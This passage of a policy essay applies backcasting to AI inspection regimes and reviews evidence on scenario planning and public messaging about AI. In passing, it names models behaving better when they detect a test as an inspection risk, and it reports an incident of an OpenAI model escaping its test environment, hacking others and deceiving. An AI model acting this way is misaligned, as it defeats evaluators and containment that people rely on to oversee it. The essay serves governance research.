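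The planner should first estimate how much work the condition would require. Suppose there are 12 frontier developers and a team of five needs three months to examine one. Each team can examine four developers a year, so three teams, or 15 people, could examine all 12 annually. If the law required examining every major model instead of every developer, and each developer made four models a year, the 48 examinations would require 12 teams, or 60 people.

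We can work backwards from the final step, in which inspectors take 12 months to examine everyone. Before they start, they need a legal right of entry, which takes 18 months to pass into law and bring into force. They also need 12 months of training, which can't begin until somebody has spent 9 months developing and trying out an inspection method. If the law is passed and brought into force during the 21 months of method development and training, the first round of inspections will finish after 33 months.

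| Months from now | What must be in place | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Every frontier developer has been inspected within the past year | A new developer is too small for the law, or works in a country without one |
| 21 | Inspectors have finished training and can enter | Developers hire the best ones for more pay, or the law covers only models on sale |
| 9 | A tested inspection method exists | Models behave better when they detect a test, or inspectors have to rely on tests that the developers chose |
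| 3 | Legislators have started work on the bill | They wait for an accident, or for proof that inspections work |
| 0 | Somebody is paying to develop the method | Funders see no need for a method that no law requires yet |

The last two rows are the decisions for this year. A foundation or government has to fund the inspection method now, because any delay there delays everything after it. Legislators have three months to spare, since the law takes 18 months and the inspectors won't be ready for 21. A laboratory could also help this year by letting the method's developers test it on one of the laboratory's models. Someone planning forwards might have started with the law and looked for inspectors once it had passed. Leaving the method until then would delay the end of the first round from month 33 to month 51.

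The table also helps a planner see which shortcuts would work. Suppose the inspectors learn by helping to develop the method, so that both take 12 months in total. These two steps would take 9 months less, but the whole plan would be only 3 months shorter, because the inspectors would then have to wait for the law. Developers could instead sign contracts allowing inspections, which might take 3 months. The first round would then end after 24 months, but it would cover only developers willing to sign, and the most careless developer is probably the least willing to sign.

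Choosing who takes part is also difficult. Pesch and Quist (2010), in *Sustainable Innovation Backcasting and Participatory Decision Making*, point out that the people with enough influence to change a system usually depend most on keeping it as it is. AI laboratories know how their models could be inspected, and they would have to cooperate, but they also have an interest in weak inspections. If the organisers leave them out, the inspection method may be unworkable. If the laboratories dominate, inspectors may never see the internal models. As a compromise, laboratories could advise on how to carry out an inspection while others decide what counts as failing it.

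Pesch and Quist add that participants can grow apart from the rest of society as they work together. A group of auditors, officials and safety researchers could easily agree on a scheme that voters find too expensive or too lenient. The organisers could invite a few sceptics, or at least show them the plan before step five begins.

A planner working backwards can also mistake one route for the only one. In the table, inspectors need a law, but insurers might make it unnecessary by refusing to cover developers who turn inspectors away. Even if every step succeeds, the inspectors may miss the fault that matters. Working backwards can show what a particular route requires, but the planner still has to ask whether there are better routes and whether the desired future is safe.

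### One vision or several?

Quist's results suggest choosing one vision if the aim is to get people to act. But Phadnis and colleagues found that experts who worked through a single scenario tended to favour the investments that suited it. Focusing on one vision could therefore help a group act but also lead it to choose the wrong actions.

Something like this may have happened in Profetas, the meat project's follow-up. It concentrated on the green pea and left out the other crops and the microbes that the original researchers had studied. Unilever, one of the companies funding it, was unenthusiastic about the choice, probably because no major international supplier of pea protein was taking part. Quist describes Valess, which used milk protein, as better in taste and texture than plant-based meat alternatives. A group that kept more options open might have noticed milk protein sooner, though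 it would have had less money to research each option.

The land-use project suggests a way to produce several visions and still follow up on them. The first workshops led to four options for sustainable food, which separate projects with different participants then developed further. Quist concludes that producing several visions early on does not hinder follow-up. Follow-up seems to become difficult later, if one group tries to develop all the visions with one budget.

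For AI, this would mean considering several futures when choosing a policy, then using a single vision to organise the people who carry it out. A foundation could compare inspections, laboratory security and a flexible testing team across futures with and without an international deal. If inspections did well enough, one group could plan backwards from a future in which developers are inspected, while other groups planned for the alternatives. Kok (2011) describes another approach, in which participants in a series of workshops on the future of Europe's fresh water combined backcasting with exploratory scenarios. A group planning AI inspections could do the same by asking which of its steps would still be worth taking if one country refused to join. Developing an inspection method would still be worthwhile, because other governments and the laboratories themselves could use it.

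A vision can also stay useful while its details change. In both successful Dutch projects, new participants adapted the vision to their own interests but kept its central idea. Profetas turned a plan for Dutch diets into a question about the world's protein supply, and other regions drew up their own versions of the land-use vision. But people can also adapt a vision until it no longer commits them to anything. If "inspectors examine every developer" becomes "developers report on their own inspections", the vision may keep its name but lose its safeguard. A group could guard against this by writing down at the start which parts it won't give up, such as the inspectors' independence and their access to internal models.

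### Is backcasting too slow for AI?

The meat project's organisers first proposed the topic in 1992. Profetas started in 1999, and Valess reached the shops in 2005. By then three of the five companies in Profetas had dropped out because of takeovers and changes of strategy. If AI does most expert work within a few years, as Patel expects, a method this slow will achieve nothing in time, and Dreborg's fifth condition will not be met.

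Most of that time didn't go into the backcasting, though. According to Quist's lecture slides, a full exercise takes six months to two years, and a simplified version for students takes a few weeks. The version on the day of the lecture was even shorter. Students were scheduled to start on the problem at 2:00 p.m., move on to a vision at 3:15 and finish their backward analysis by 5:30. They had no real interests at stake, and they could skip the fifth step, which requires someone to pay.

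The Dutch projects lost years at that last step. The land-use project handed over its plans in December 1997, but the follow-up couldn't start until late 1999 because the Ministry of Agriculture wouldn't fund the whole programme, so its supporters had to apply to ordinary funding schemes for one piece at a time. Profetas lost a similar amount of time to reviews and to two research councils whose rules didn't match. An AI project could avoid some of this delay if a funder set money aside before the workshop and agreed to decide on the results within a month.

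People can revise an inspection method in weeks, whereas developing a new food takes years of product and safety tests. Other delays would be harder to avoid. A legislature won't pass a law faster because AI is improving faster, and inspectors still need training. AI could shorten some steps by helping to draft the bill and analyse a model's behaviour, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for a parliamentary vote.

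In the inspection example, 33 months from December 2026 is September 2029. This is just in time if Patel's date of 2030 is right, but too late if AI reaches that point in 2027, which he considers possible. Erdil's median forecast of 2040 leaves time to pass the law, discover its faults and amend it. A planner who doesn't know which forecast is right should start with the steps that take longest and can't wait, in this case the inspection method.

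She should also prefer steps that are useful even if the others never happen. Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if there is no slowdown. In that case, even the 24-month route through contracts would be too slow, and a half-finished law would protect nobody. A trial inspection at one laboratory this spring might still find a dangerous fault.

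## What governments have done with scenarios and visions

Government planners have used scenarios since the 1950s, long enough to learn whether describing the future leads to better policy. Most of their publications explain how they ran an exercise. Far fewer cover what a minister or a town council did next, and the people who ran the exercise often wrote those accounts.

### What evaluators found

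*Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review by the RAND Corporation and RAND Europe for the European Environment Agency, covered 52 works that tried to evaluate scenarios rather than just describe them. It found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that people often claim. Only one of the works, by Phelps and colleagues, measured whether organisations that used scenarios performed better, and it covered British water companies and IT consultancies, not governments. The review found no study that had later checked whether scenarios led organisations to choose strategies that coped better with surprises.

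These reviewers' sceptical verdict on scenarios is more believable because they had reasons to favour the method. The method began at RAND, and one of the reviewers, Robert Lempert, had developed a newer technique that the review recommends.

Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro, who oversaw the European Environment Agency's review, found in a 2009 article that public officials mostly used scenarios early on, to draw attention to a problem or get interested groups talking. They found much less evidence that officials used them to design a policy, choose between options or carry out a decision. The agency's review includes a similar example from climate policy, where the main users of scenarios were other researchers, who fed them into further models.

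No one keeps a complete list of futures exercises, so no one knows how often they change decisions. Researchers who revisited 23 local scenario projects from 2003 to 2014 found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two. The true number may be higher because effects can go unrecorded, but it would have to be much higher for the method to deserve its reputation.

Governments also face obstacles that companies mostly avoid. When Shell's planners wrote scenarios, they knew whose decisions they wanted to inform. An environment ministry can write an excellent scenario about farming, but the agriculture ministry controls the subsidies, the finance ministry controls the money, and neither asked for the scenario. Even a scenario's writers may not agree on what it means. At a Dutch institute for spatial research, observers found that staff interpreted the two axes of their scenario grid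 in three contradictory ways. The project went ahead anyway, and its publications differed in how they treated the axes.

Public bodies also tend to write scenarios about what already worries them. Before September 2001, an American commission that warned of a huge terrorist attack examined 20 scenario studies of national security. All 20 mostly extended the concerns of the time into the future.

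The review found that managers may reject a scenario that identifies a threat if they see no workable response to it. This gives some support to positive visions, because a vision that includes a response could keep them listening. But the finding comes from private companies, and an ordinary plan would also supply a response.

Later reports are more positive. The European Environment Agency (2011) studied 12 EU countries over three years and reported that governments in several of them were paying more attention to long-term methods when writing environmental policy. PBL's *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019) describes Dutch scenario use as relatively well institutionalised, with scenarios informing policies on water and nature conservation. However, both organisations produce scenarios themselves, and using scenarios regularly doesn't necessarily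 lead to better decisions.

Reformers have suggested many ways to increase the influence of this work. *The influence of futures work on public policy and sustainability* (Riedy, 2009) recommends better methods, more political engagement, training for individuals and wider participation. Others have proposed a permanent centre to supply legislators with long-range forecasts, and watchdogs to report on how governments respond to them. These proposals rest on sensible guesses about why so many exercises had no effect, but few people have tested those guesses.

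### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

A Japanese approach called Future Design has better experimental evidence than most similar methods. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo invented it to address the problem that people who haven't been born yet can't take part in decisions that will affect them. Some or all of the participants imagine that they live in a future year, such as 2060, and argue on behalf of the people alive then.

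Researchers test this with a game in which three people form a "generation" and choose between two options. In one version, the first group can take 1,200 points, which lowers what every later group can earn by 300, or take 900, which leaves later groups unharmed. If five groups in a row take the larger sum, they earn 1,200, 900, 600, 300 and 0, for a total of 3,000. If all five take the smaller sum, they earn a total of 4,500. But later groups can't reward or punish earlier ones, so a selfish group always takes the larger sum.

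*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* reports the first laboratory test, which used students in Japan. The sustainable option was chosen by 28% of ordinary groups and 60% of groups in which one member represented future generations. The representatives also appear to have influenced the other members of their groups, 54% of whom ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in ordinary groups. However, the 60 groups belonged to only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the results are weaker evidence than 60 independent groups would provide.

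The result didn't carry over to Dhaka, Bangladesh. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2023) compared three versions of the game there, with 396 people from many occupations. In the second version, one member of each group served as "minister of future". In the third, all three members first imagined that they were the next generation and discussed what they would ask the present one to do. They then returned to their real position and chose, with an anonymous vote if their choice differed from their earlier request.

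| Version | Groups | Chose the sustainable option | Same, when all three members were self-interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 42 | 31% | 12% |
| One "minister of future" | 42 | 29% | 4% |
| Everyone first plays the next generation | 48 | 81% | 80% |

The last column uses a separate test of how people divide money with a stranger. By this measure, about three-quarters of the Dhaka participants were self-interested, whereas about 60% of the Japanese students had put fairness or the joint total first. Shahrier and colleagues think this explains why a single representative failed in Dhaka, since one person can do little when both colleagues are self-interested.

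The jump to 81% is large, but the researchers ran the third version more than a year after the other two, so the method may not be the only difference. People who have just asked their predecessors to be generous may also feel awkward about being selfish right afterwards. Shahrier and colleagues see this discomfort as one way the method could work, but it may wear off before a council votes on its budget. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) found that people deciding alone also made more sustainable choices after taking the viewpoint of later generations, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on group pressure.

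The game provides little evidence about visions, because nobody in it describes a future society. Participants only have to imagine being the people harmed by today's choices, and they know exactly how much those people will lose under each option. An official deciding how fast AI should advance has no such figures, so she could care deeply about people in 2060 and still pick the policy that harms them.

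### Yahaba's water pipes

The best-known real case is Yahaba, a town in northern Japan whose water system dates from 1966. The order of events makes its residents' new willingness to pay more for water a poor example, though admirers of Future Design often mention it.

Ritsuji Yoshioka, an official in the town's planning division, described the case in 2019 in a magazine of the Japan Economic Foundation. The town first asked 1,000 people what they wanted and received 954 answers. People wanted lower charges and safe, good-tasting water. Another group of residents, the "waterworks supporters", began with the same wishes, but then toured purification plants, tasted the water and studied what would happen if old pipes failed. After several meetings, they recommended adding ¥200 to water charges to build up a reserve.

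All of this happened before anyone took the role of a future resident. Yoshioka himself credits good information and two-way discussion with the water department. The residents who joined may also have cared more about pipes than their neighbours did, but they started out wanting the same things as everyone else.

Yahaba turned to Future Design partly because ¥200 would pay for only a few hundred metres of new pipe. The town used the method in its jobs and population strategy and in its plan for managing public buildings and infrastructure. The waterworks supporters then imagined themselves in 2060 and discussed how to pay for replacing the pipes every 70 years. They proposed a thorough review of charges and raised matters that earlier workshops had missed, such as repairing the roads above the pipes. The town used the resulting picture of Yahaba in 2060 to help prepare its business strategies.

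Yahaba used a vision in official planning, which is more than most exercises achieve. But Yoshioka was promoting Future Design as part of his job, and his account doesn't show which clauses of the plans would have been different without it. The town had already spent months explaining its pipes to residents, and it might have reached a similar review by also asking them how the town would pay for the rest.

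Later trials have tried to isolate the effect of changing viewpoints. Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues (2025), in *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, worked with 15 employees of the waterworks bureau in Suita, a city of about 370,000 near Osaka. In five sessions during August and September 2022, the employees did the following:

1. They described Suita and its water supply in 2050 from today's viewpoint, and proposed measures for the long-term plan that starts in 2030.
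2. They assessed a water policy decision from 30 years earlier and gave advice to the people who had made it.
3. They imagined living in 2050 and described the city again.
4. Still speaking as people of 2050, they described the water supply and proposed measures for the same plan.
5. They commented on other groups' proposals, revised their own and wrote a message to the bureau's staff of 2022.

When the groups took the later viewpoint, they produced different visions, measures and criteria for choosing between them. They paid more attention to how households use water, and some proposals reflected a sense of crisis. This is evidence that their judgement changed, but every group took today's viewpoint first. By the fourth session, they had spent another five hours on the subject and were answering familiar questions, which could have changed their proposals even without the new viewpoint.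 A group that spent all five sessions in the present would have been a useful comparison.

*Policy design by "imaginary future generations" with systems thinking* (Hara, Nomaguchi and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Kyoto's planning for decarbonisation by 2050. According to the 2025 article's summary of earlier decarbonisation trials, officials who spoke for the future moved from individual measures towards whole new systems, even ones that would be hard to introduce today. Such ambition could help a city whose planning has stalled, but it could also produce plans that nobody carries out. Researchers will need to look at budgets several years later to see which happened.

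### Mont Fleur and the problem of credit

South Africa's Mont Fleur scenarios are perhaps the most famous case of a futures exercise changing a country. In 1991 and 1992, while the white government and the African National Congress (ANC) were negotiating the end of apartheid, 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people met at a conference centre near Cape Town. Adam Kahane, then a scenario planner at Shell, led the workshops. The group produced four stories about the next ten years, which followed from three questions:

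- Do the negotiations lead to a settlement? If not, the government hides from reality and the conflict continues ("Ostrich").
- Is the transition quick and decisive? If not, a weak coalition satisfies nobody and investors stay away ("Lame Duck").
- Are the new government's economic policies sustainable? If not, it spends heavily, is popular for a while, then crashes the economy ("Icarus"). If so, the country rises slowly and together ("Flight of the Flamingos").

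The Mont Fleur group published its scenarios in a newspaper supplement and presented them to political parties, companies and civic groups. Two participants from the ANC, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later became finance minister and governor of the central bank. In 1996, Manuel introduced a programme that cut the budget deficit, which disappointed many on the left who had expected much more public spending. Admirers of Mont Fleur credit the scenarios with making the ANC more cautious about money.

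There is some direct evidence for this. Mboweni assured an audience in 1999 that South Africa was not Icarus, so he certainly remembered the story. Manuel told Kahane that a fair amount of the government's policy went back to Mont Fleur, though indirectly. Both men were describing their own influences years afterwards, and much of the evidence comes from Kahane, who built his later career on this kind of workshop.

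Other pressures pushed the ANC in the same direction. Nelson Mandela began to move away from nationalisation at the World Economic Forum in early 1992, before the group had published its scenarios. In 1993, the country's interim leadership accepted conditions on public spending to get a loan from the International Monetary Fund. The new government inherited large debts, and the currency fell sharply a few months before Manuel announced his programme. Any finance minister in that position would have worried about investors, even without the Icarus scenario.

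The ANC also sent Manuel and Mboweni to Mont Fleur because they were already working on its economic policy. They would probably have risen to important economic posts anyway. To isolate the workshop's effect, a historian would need records of what each participant thought before the first meeting, and a comparison with ANC economists who held similar views but did not attend. Without these, it is still reasonable to believe that Mont Fleur gave some future ministers a shared vocabulary, and perhaps strengthened a view they were already forming, but the claim that it changed the country's economic policy goes well beyond the evidence.

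Even if the claim is true, it supports threat scenarios more than positive visions. The story people credit, Icarus, is a warning, and the hopeful story mostly described what would happen if the country avoided the three disasters. Manuel's programme reduced the deficit, but growth and employment fell well short of its targets, and South Africans still argue about whether more spending would have done better.

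### Writing the end state into law

A net-zero target is a desired end state in which a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. This vision lacks detail, since it doesn't describe how people will heat their homes or earn a living, but observers can check whether a country has achieved it. Some countries have made their targets law. In 2017 Sweden adopted a target for 2045, and in 2019 Britain legislated for 2050.

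Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is the best example of what legislation can add to a vision. It originally required an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. It also requires the government to set an emissions limit for each five-year period, about 12 years ahead, and to publish policies for meeting these limits. An independent committee recommends the limits and reports to Parliament every year on progress, and ministers have to reply. The law therefore forces the government to do part of a backcast from 2050.

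Courts have enforced the duty to publish policies, which they couldn't have done with the Flight of the Flamingos scenario. In 2022, the High Court ruled that the minister had approved Britain's net-zero strategy without enough information about what each policy would contribute. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed in the mid-2030s, but the published strategy didn't mention the remaining 5%. The government wrote a more detailed plan, and in 2024 the court found that unlawful too.

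Moving from 80% to net zero also changed the argument about exceptions. The owner of an airline or a steelworks could hope to be part of the remaining 20% under the old target, but net zero requires somebody to remove every tonne the company still emits. Requiring inspections of "every frontier developer" rather than "most" of them would have the same advantage, since each laboratory would otherwise lobby to be exempt.

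It is harder to show that such laws reduce emissions. British emissions were about a fifth below their 1990 level when the Act passed, and are now less than half that level. But much of the later fall came from replacing coal power, which cheap wind turbines, European rules and a carbon tax also encouraged. For a 2021 article, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan interviewed people who had worked with the Act, who said that it had given policy a clear long-term direction but was less good at making governments deliver. Many of them had helped to write or run the system, so their criticism is probably more informative than their praise.

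Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) studied the effect of climate laws on emissions in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. Each additional law was associated with 0.78% lower carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output during its first three years, and 1.79% lower after that. If the effects of separate laws multiply, ten older laws would leave emissions about 17% lower than without them. The study compared countries with their own earlier records, which strengthens the evidence, but a government that passes climate laws may also be doing other things to cut emissions. Most of these laws came before net-zero targets and included ordinary measures, such as support for renewable energy. The study is therefore decent evidence that climate laws work, but it can't show that writing down an end state adds to their effect.

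A government can meet a legal target without serving its purpose. Britain's net zero target counts only emissions within the country, so closing a British steelworks and importing the steel brings the country closer to the target even if the foreign steelworks pollutes more. A later parliament can also abolish the target. In October 2025, the Conservatives, who had been in government when Britain adopted net zero, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which sets it.

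### What the influential exercises had in common

In each case with a plausible effect, somebody involved could act on the result. Yahaba's planning staff ran workshops for plans they were writing themselves. Manuel and Mboweni soon held the relevant posts. The Dutch backcasting projects with the most follow-up also had people in ministries and companies who protected them. An outside group that publishes a vision online starts without such people. According to the European Environment Agency review, scenarios also often affect the people who help develop them more than those who read the published version.

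The exercises also came when a decision was due. Yahaba had to do something about its ageing pipes, and South Africa's negotiators had to agree on some kind of government. Timing may matter more than the quality of the writing. Even a detailed, well-written account of AI inspections would have little effect in a year when no legislature was considering a bill.

Scenarios and visions also needed an institution for their effects to last through changes of government. Britain's climate committee keeps reporting whether or not ministers are enthusiastic. Dutch water planning has a commissioner and its own fund, so scenarios about sea level reach people who have money to spend on dikes. Such institutions take years to build, but they can greatly speed up later decisions. Britain adopted net zero about eight weeks after its committee recommended it, because Parliament only had to change one number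 in an existing law. A government that can't yet agree on a final goal for AI could similarly start by creating a body that sets interim goals and reports on them, then tighten the goals as evidence arrives.

The advantages these cases shared do not include a detailed positive vision. Yahaba's residents agreed to pay more before they had one, the story people remember from Mont Fleur is a warning, and net zero is little more than a number. Like Shell's success story, these cases became known because of what happened afterwards, so other exercises may have had the same advantages and had no effect.

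The next time governments commission a vision of AI, they could cheaply gather better evidence on whether it influences decisions. Before the first workshop, officials could name the decision the vision is meant to inform, such as the review of an inspection law, and privately record which option they would choose. Outside evaluators could then compare those choices with the final decision and interview the officials who did not attend the workshops.

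## How hopeful and threatening messages affect public support

A vision can also influence decisions through the public. If citizens hear about a good future with AI and start to want it, they may support the laws it requires, and legislators may pass those laws to please them. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell et al., 2024) cites research in which public support was the best predictor of whether governments adopt a climate policy. This route doesn't require officials to read anything, but thousands of people have to hear the message, remember it and care enough for a politician to notice.

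Studies of public opinion measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Concern is how much people worry about a problem. Policy support is whether they say they favour a particular measure, such as mandatory testing of AI models. Action is whether they give up time, money or a vote for that measure. Someone who is terrified of AI may still oppose regulation because she distrusts the government, while someone who worries little may favour testing. People can also favour testing but never attend a public meeting about it.

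*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which Engagious, a consultancy, played political messages about AI to American conservatives and liberals. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including federal testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

### Imagining a better society

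In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked which features of an imagined society are linked to support for creating it. Across eight studies, 595 participants pictured the year 2050 after a change such as successful action on climate change, looser abortion laws or legal marijuana. They rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, technology and people's character and values. Only benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, consistently predicted participants' present attitudes and intentions.

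If this holds for AI, readers may care less about a tenfold increase in the world economy than about whether people would treat each other better. But the studies averaged only about 74 participants each, and their results were correlations, so someone may imagine kinder people in 2050 because she already supports legalizing marijuana.

Visions of AI may be at a disadvantage in winning public support. *Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) compared two common kinds of ideal society and found that people associated the green one with more warmth and positive emotion than the science-fiction one. *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action*, a review, adds that people are more likely to act for a sustainable world if they find it attractive, and that mentioning side benefits such as stronger communities helps. Visions of a future with treaty inspections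 and chip counts might therefore win more support if they also described community life.

The best evidence that imagining a good society can make people want change comes from *Functions of Utopia* (2018). In one experiment with 201 Americans, some participants first wrote about their ideal society. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to do things like donate to a group working for change, volunteer or talk to friends about it. Those who had described an ideal society averaged 4.76 and the others 4.34, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. They were also less satisfied with their present society (by 0.45 standard deviations) and less inclined to think it fair (by 0.50).

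The comparison group in that experiment wrote nothing, so perhaps any writing would have had this effect. In a second experiment, with 197 people, the comparison groups wrote about an ordinary day or about present society. Describing a utopia still increased people's willingness to act. It worked equally well whether or not people then described present society, but people who described present society first were no more willing to act than the comparison groups.

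This is surprising, given the experiments in which positive fantasies lowered people's energy. The researchers suggest that people who imagine an ideal society automatically compare it with their own, which they might not do when daydreaming about a good week. However, the researchers measured only intentions, minutes after the writing. Participants also each chose their own utopia. One might have abolished taxes and another private property, so a general wish for change wouldn't mean support for any particular bill.

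### Eleven climate messages in 63 countries

Climate researchers have run a much larger test that measured action that required effort. Vlasceanu's team randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a comparison group that read a literary passage. In one exercise, people wrote a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. In another, they read "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change.

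The researchers measured belief in climate change and support for climate policies, both from 0 to 100, and asked whether people would share a climate fact on social media. Participants could then have real trees planted by completing up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, with one tree planted per page.

| Outcome | Best of the eleven | Letter to a child | Doom messages |
|---|---|---|---|
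| Belief | Making climate change feel closer (+2.3 points) | Not the best | Not the best |
| Policy support | The letter (+2.6 points) | +2.6 points | Lowered support among people with low to moderate belief |
| Sharing | Doom messages (+12.1%) | Smaller gain | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None beat the comparison group | Fewer trees | Fewer trees |

Fear led to the most sharing, while the letter raised policy support the most, so which message works best depends on the outcome measured. The letter raised support among nearly everyone, from sceptics to firm believers. But it is weak evidence for positive visions, because participants described their own present actions to someone they cared about and did not have to describe a good future. It is more like Future Design, where people speak for later generations.

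The tree-planting result may understate how well the exercises worked. The exercises that reduced planting were also the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five exercises increased tree planting, though the letter and the doom messages weren't among them. More than half of the comparison group also completed all eight pages, so those participants couldn't have planted more trees whatever they had read.

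Experts are not much help in choosing between messages. In a linked study, behavioural scientists failed to predict how the exercises would affect tree planting. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which tested a different set of messages, found that giving people information about their carbon footprint didn't change their behaviour, although major environmental organisations promote this approach. We should expect similar surprises with AI, where people have tested far fewer messages.

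### Messages about AI

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read a statement by a fictitious politician, and the rest read none. The optimistic politician said AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote them. The pessimistic one said they would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two.

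Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and whether they would sign one of three online petitions, each matching one of the three statements. The table gives the result for people who read no statement, then the change from that result, in percentage points, for each group that read one.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
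| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The threatening statement raised demand for intervention but didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement lowered both demand for intervention and willingness to sign, the latter mostly because fewer people were willing to sign the pessimistic petition. The question about intervention is a rough measure, since a politician who subsidises AI is also intervening. When participants chose specific policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for constraints on large technology companies.

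About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of all participants did. Battiston and colleagues couldn't link the real signatures to the statements, so they couldn't tell which message produced more of them. When they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences. An American election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may have weakened the effect, but people normally see political messages alongside other news.

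The effects may depend on how closely a message matches the policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a positive text about AI saving energy, a negative text about the energy AI uses, or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, though that drop could be due to chance. The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while the negative text lowered it by 6.3.

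Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text and the subsidy were both about energy use in buildings, whereas the negative text was about AI in general. This gives some reason to think that a vision that specifically mentions inspections would raise support for an inspection bill more than a general vision of a safe and prosperous world would. The experiment also suggests that enthusiasm about AI's benefits may not lead to support for safety rules, since here it mostly led to support for buying more AI.

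Threat messages also differ in their effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something as bad, came last in every demographic group. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which stayed higher than worry about catastrophe throughout. These results are about concern, so they don't show whether readers would back a particular law.

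Events since then may have made catastrophe easier to believe in. In its first round of focus groups, in July 2026, Engagious cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the August round, it replaced them with a real incident: an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The consultancy reports that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. But it also changed other parts of the script and didn't assign people to versions at random, so this is more a promising idea for an experiment than a measured effect.

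Engagious also played participants a "techno-optimistic" script, and they didn't believe its claims about longer lives, food production and the economy. The firm was developing messages in favour of safety rules and used this script as the opposition's case, so it may not have been the strongest version of the optimistic case. People do accept some hopeful claims. In an early 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% of Americans expected AI to be good for medical research. A promise of better cancer drugs may be more persuasive than a promise to double the human lifespan, even to people who want to live much longer.

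### Does hope make the problem seem less urgent?

Some people worry that citizens who hear about a wonderful future will become complacent and leave AI companies alone. The optimistic politician's effect on demand for intervention fits this worry. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) breaks down the same poll by people's view of AI, and its results fit too. Among those who were very negative about AI, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who were very positive.

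The poll can't show that hope caused the difference. A person who distrusts technology companies may dislike AI and want regulation for the same reason. Also, only 84 respondents were very positive. But even in this group, just 4% said the government had regulated AI too much, and most of the others thought it had done about the right amount. People who are enthusiastic about AI seem more likely to be satisfied with current regulation than hostile to it.

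In the utopia experiments, by contrast, people who imagined an ideal society became less content with the present one. The two results may involve different kinds of hope. The politician in Battiston's experiment predicted that AI would turn out well, which gives listeners little reason to do anything, whereas participants who described a utopia were thinking about something they didn't have. If this is right, "AI will cure most diseases" would lower urgency, while "AI could cure most diseases, but only if inspectors catch the dangerous models first" might not. None of these studies tested those two sentences. In the closest test, the balanced politician raised demand for intervention but made people less willing to sign a petition, so adding a warning to a hopeful message may not be enough to get people to act.

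A small loss of urgency might not matter much for policy support, because most Americans already favour strong rules. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Such figures depend heavily on wording. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%, a majority in every case. That 19-point range is nearly three times the largest effect of any statement on demand for intervention in Battiston's experiment.

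The main thing legislators lack, then, is evidence that voters will reward or punish them over AI. Hopeful messages might make voters more or less likely to do so, and we can't tell which from the experiments because they measured so little action that takes effort or sacrifice. None of these AI experiments compared a concrete positive vision with a threat, either. The optimistic politician promised growth and jobs but described no institutions or stages, and the pessimistic one warned about unemployment, not about losing control of AI.

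A fair test would compare three texts of equal length: a prediction that AI will go well, a vision of a good future that depends on named safeguards, and a scenario in which those safeguards are missing. Researchers would need about 4,000 people per text to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference in policy support from a baseline of 64%. If 3% of readers normally sign a real petition, detecting a rise to 4% would take about 5,300 people per text. Researchers should also ask about policy again a couple of months later, because a change in opinion that lasts only an afternoon won't have much influence on a legislator who votes months afterward.

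## How promises attract money and weaken caution

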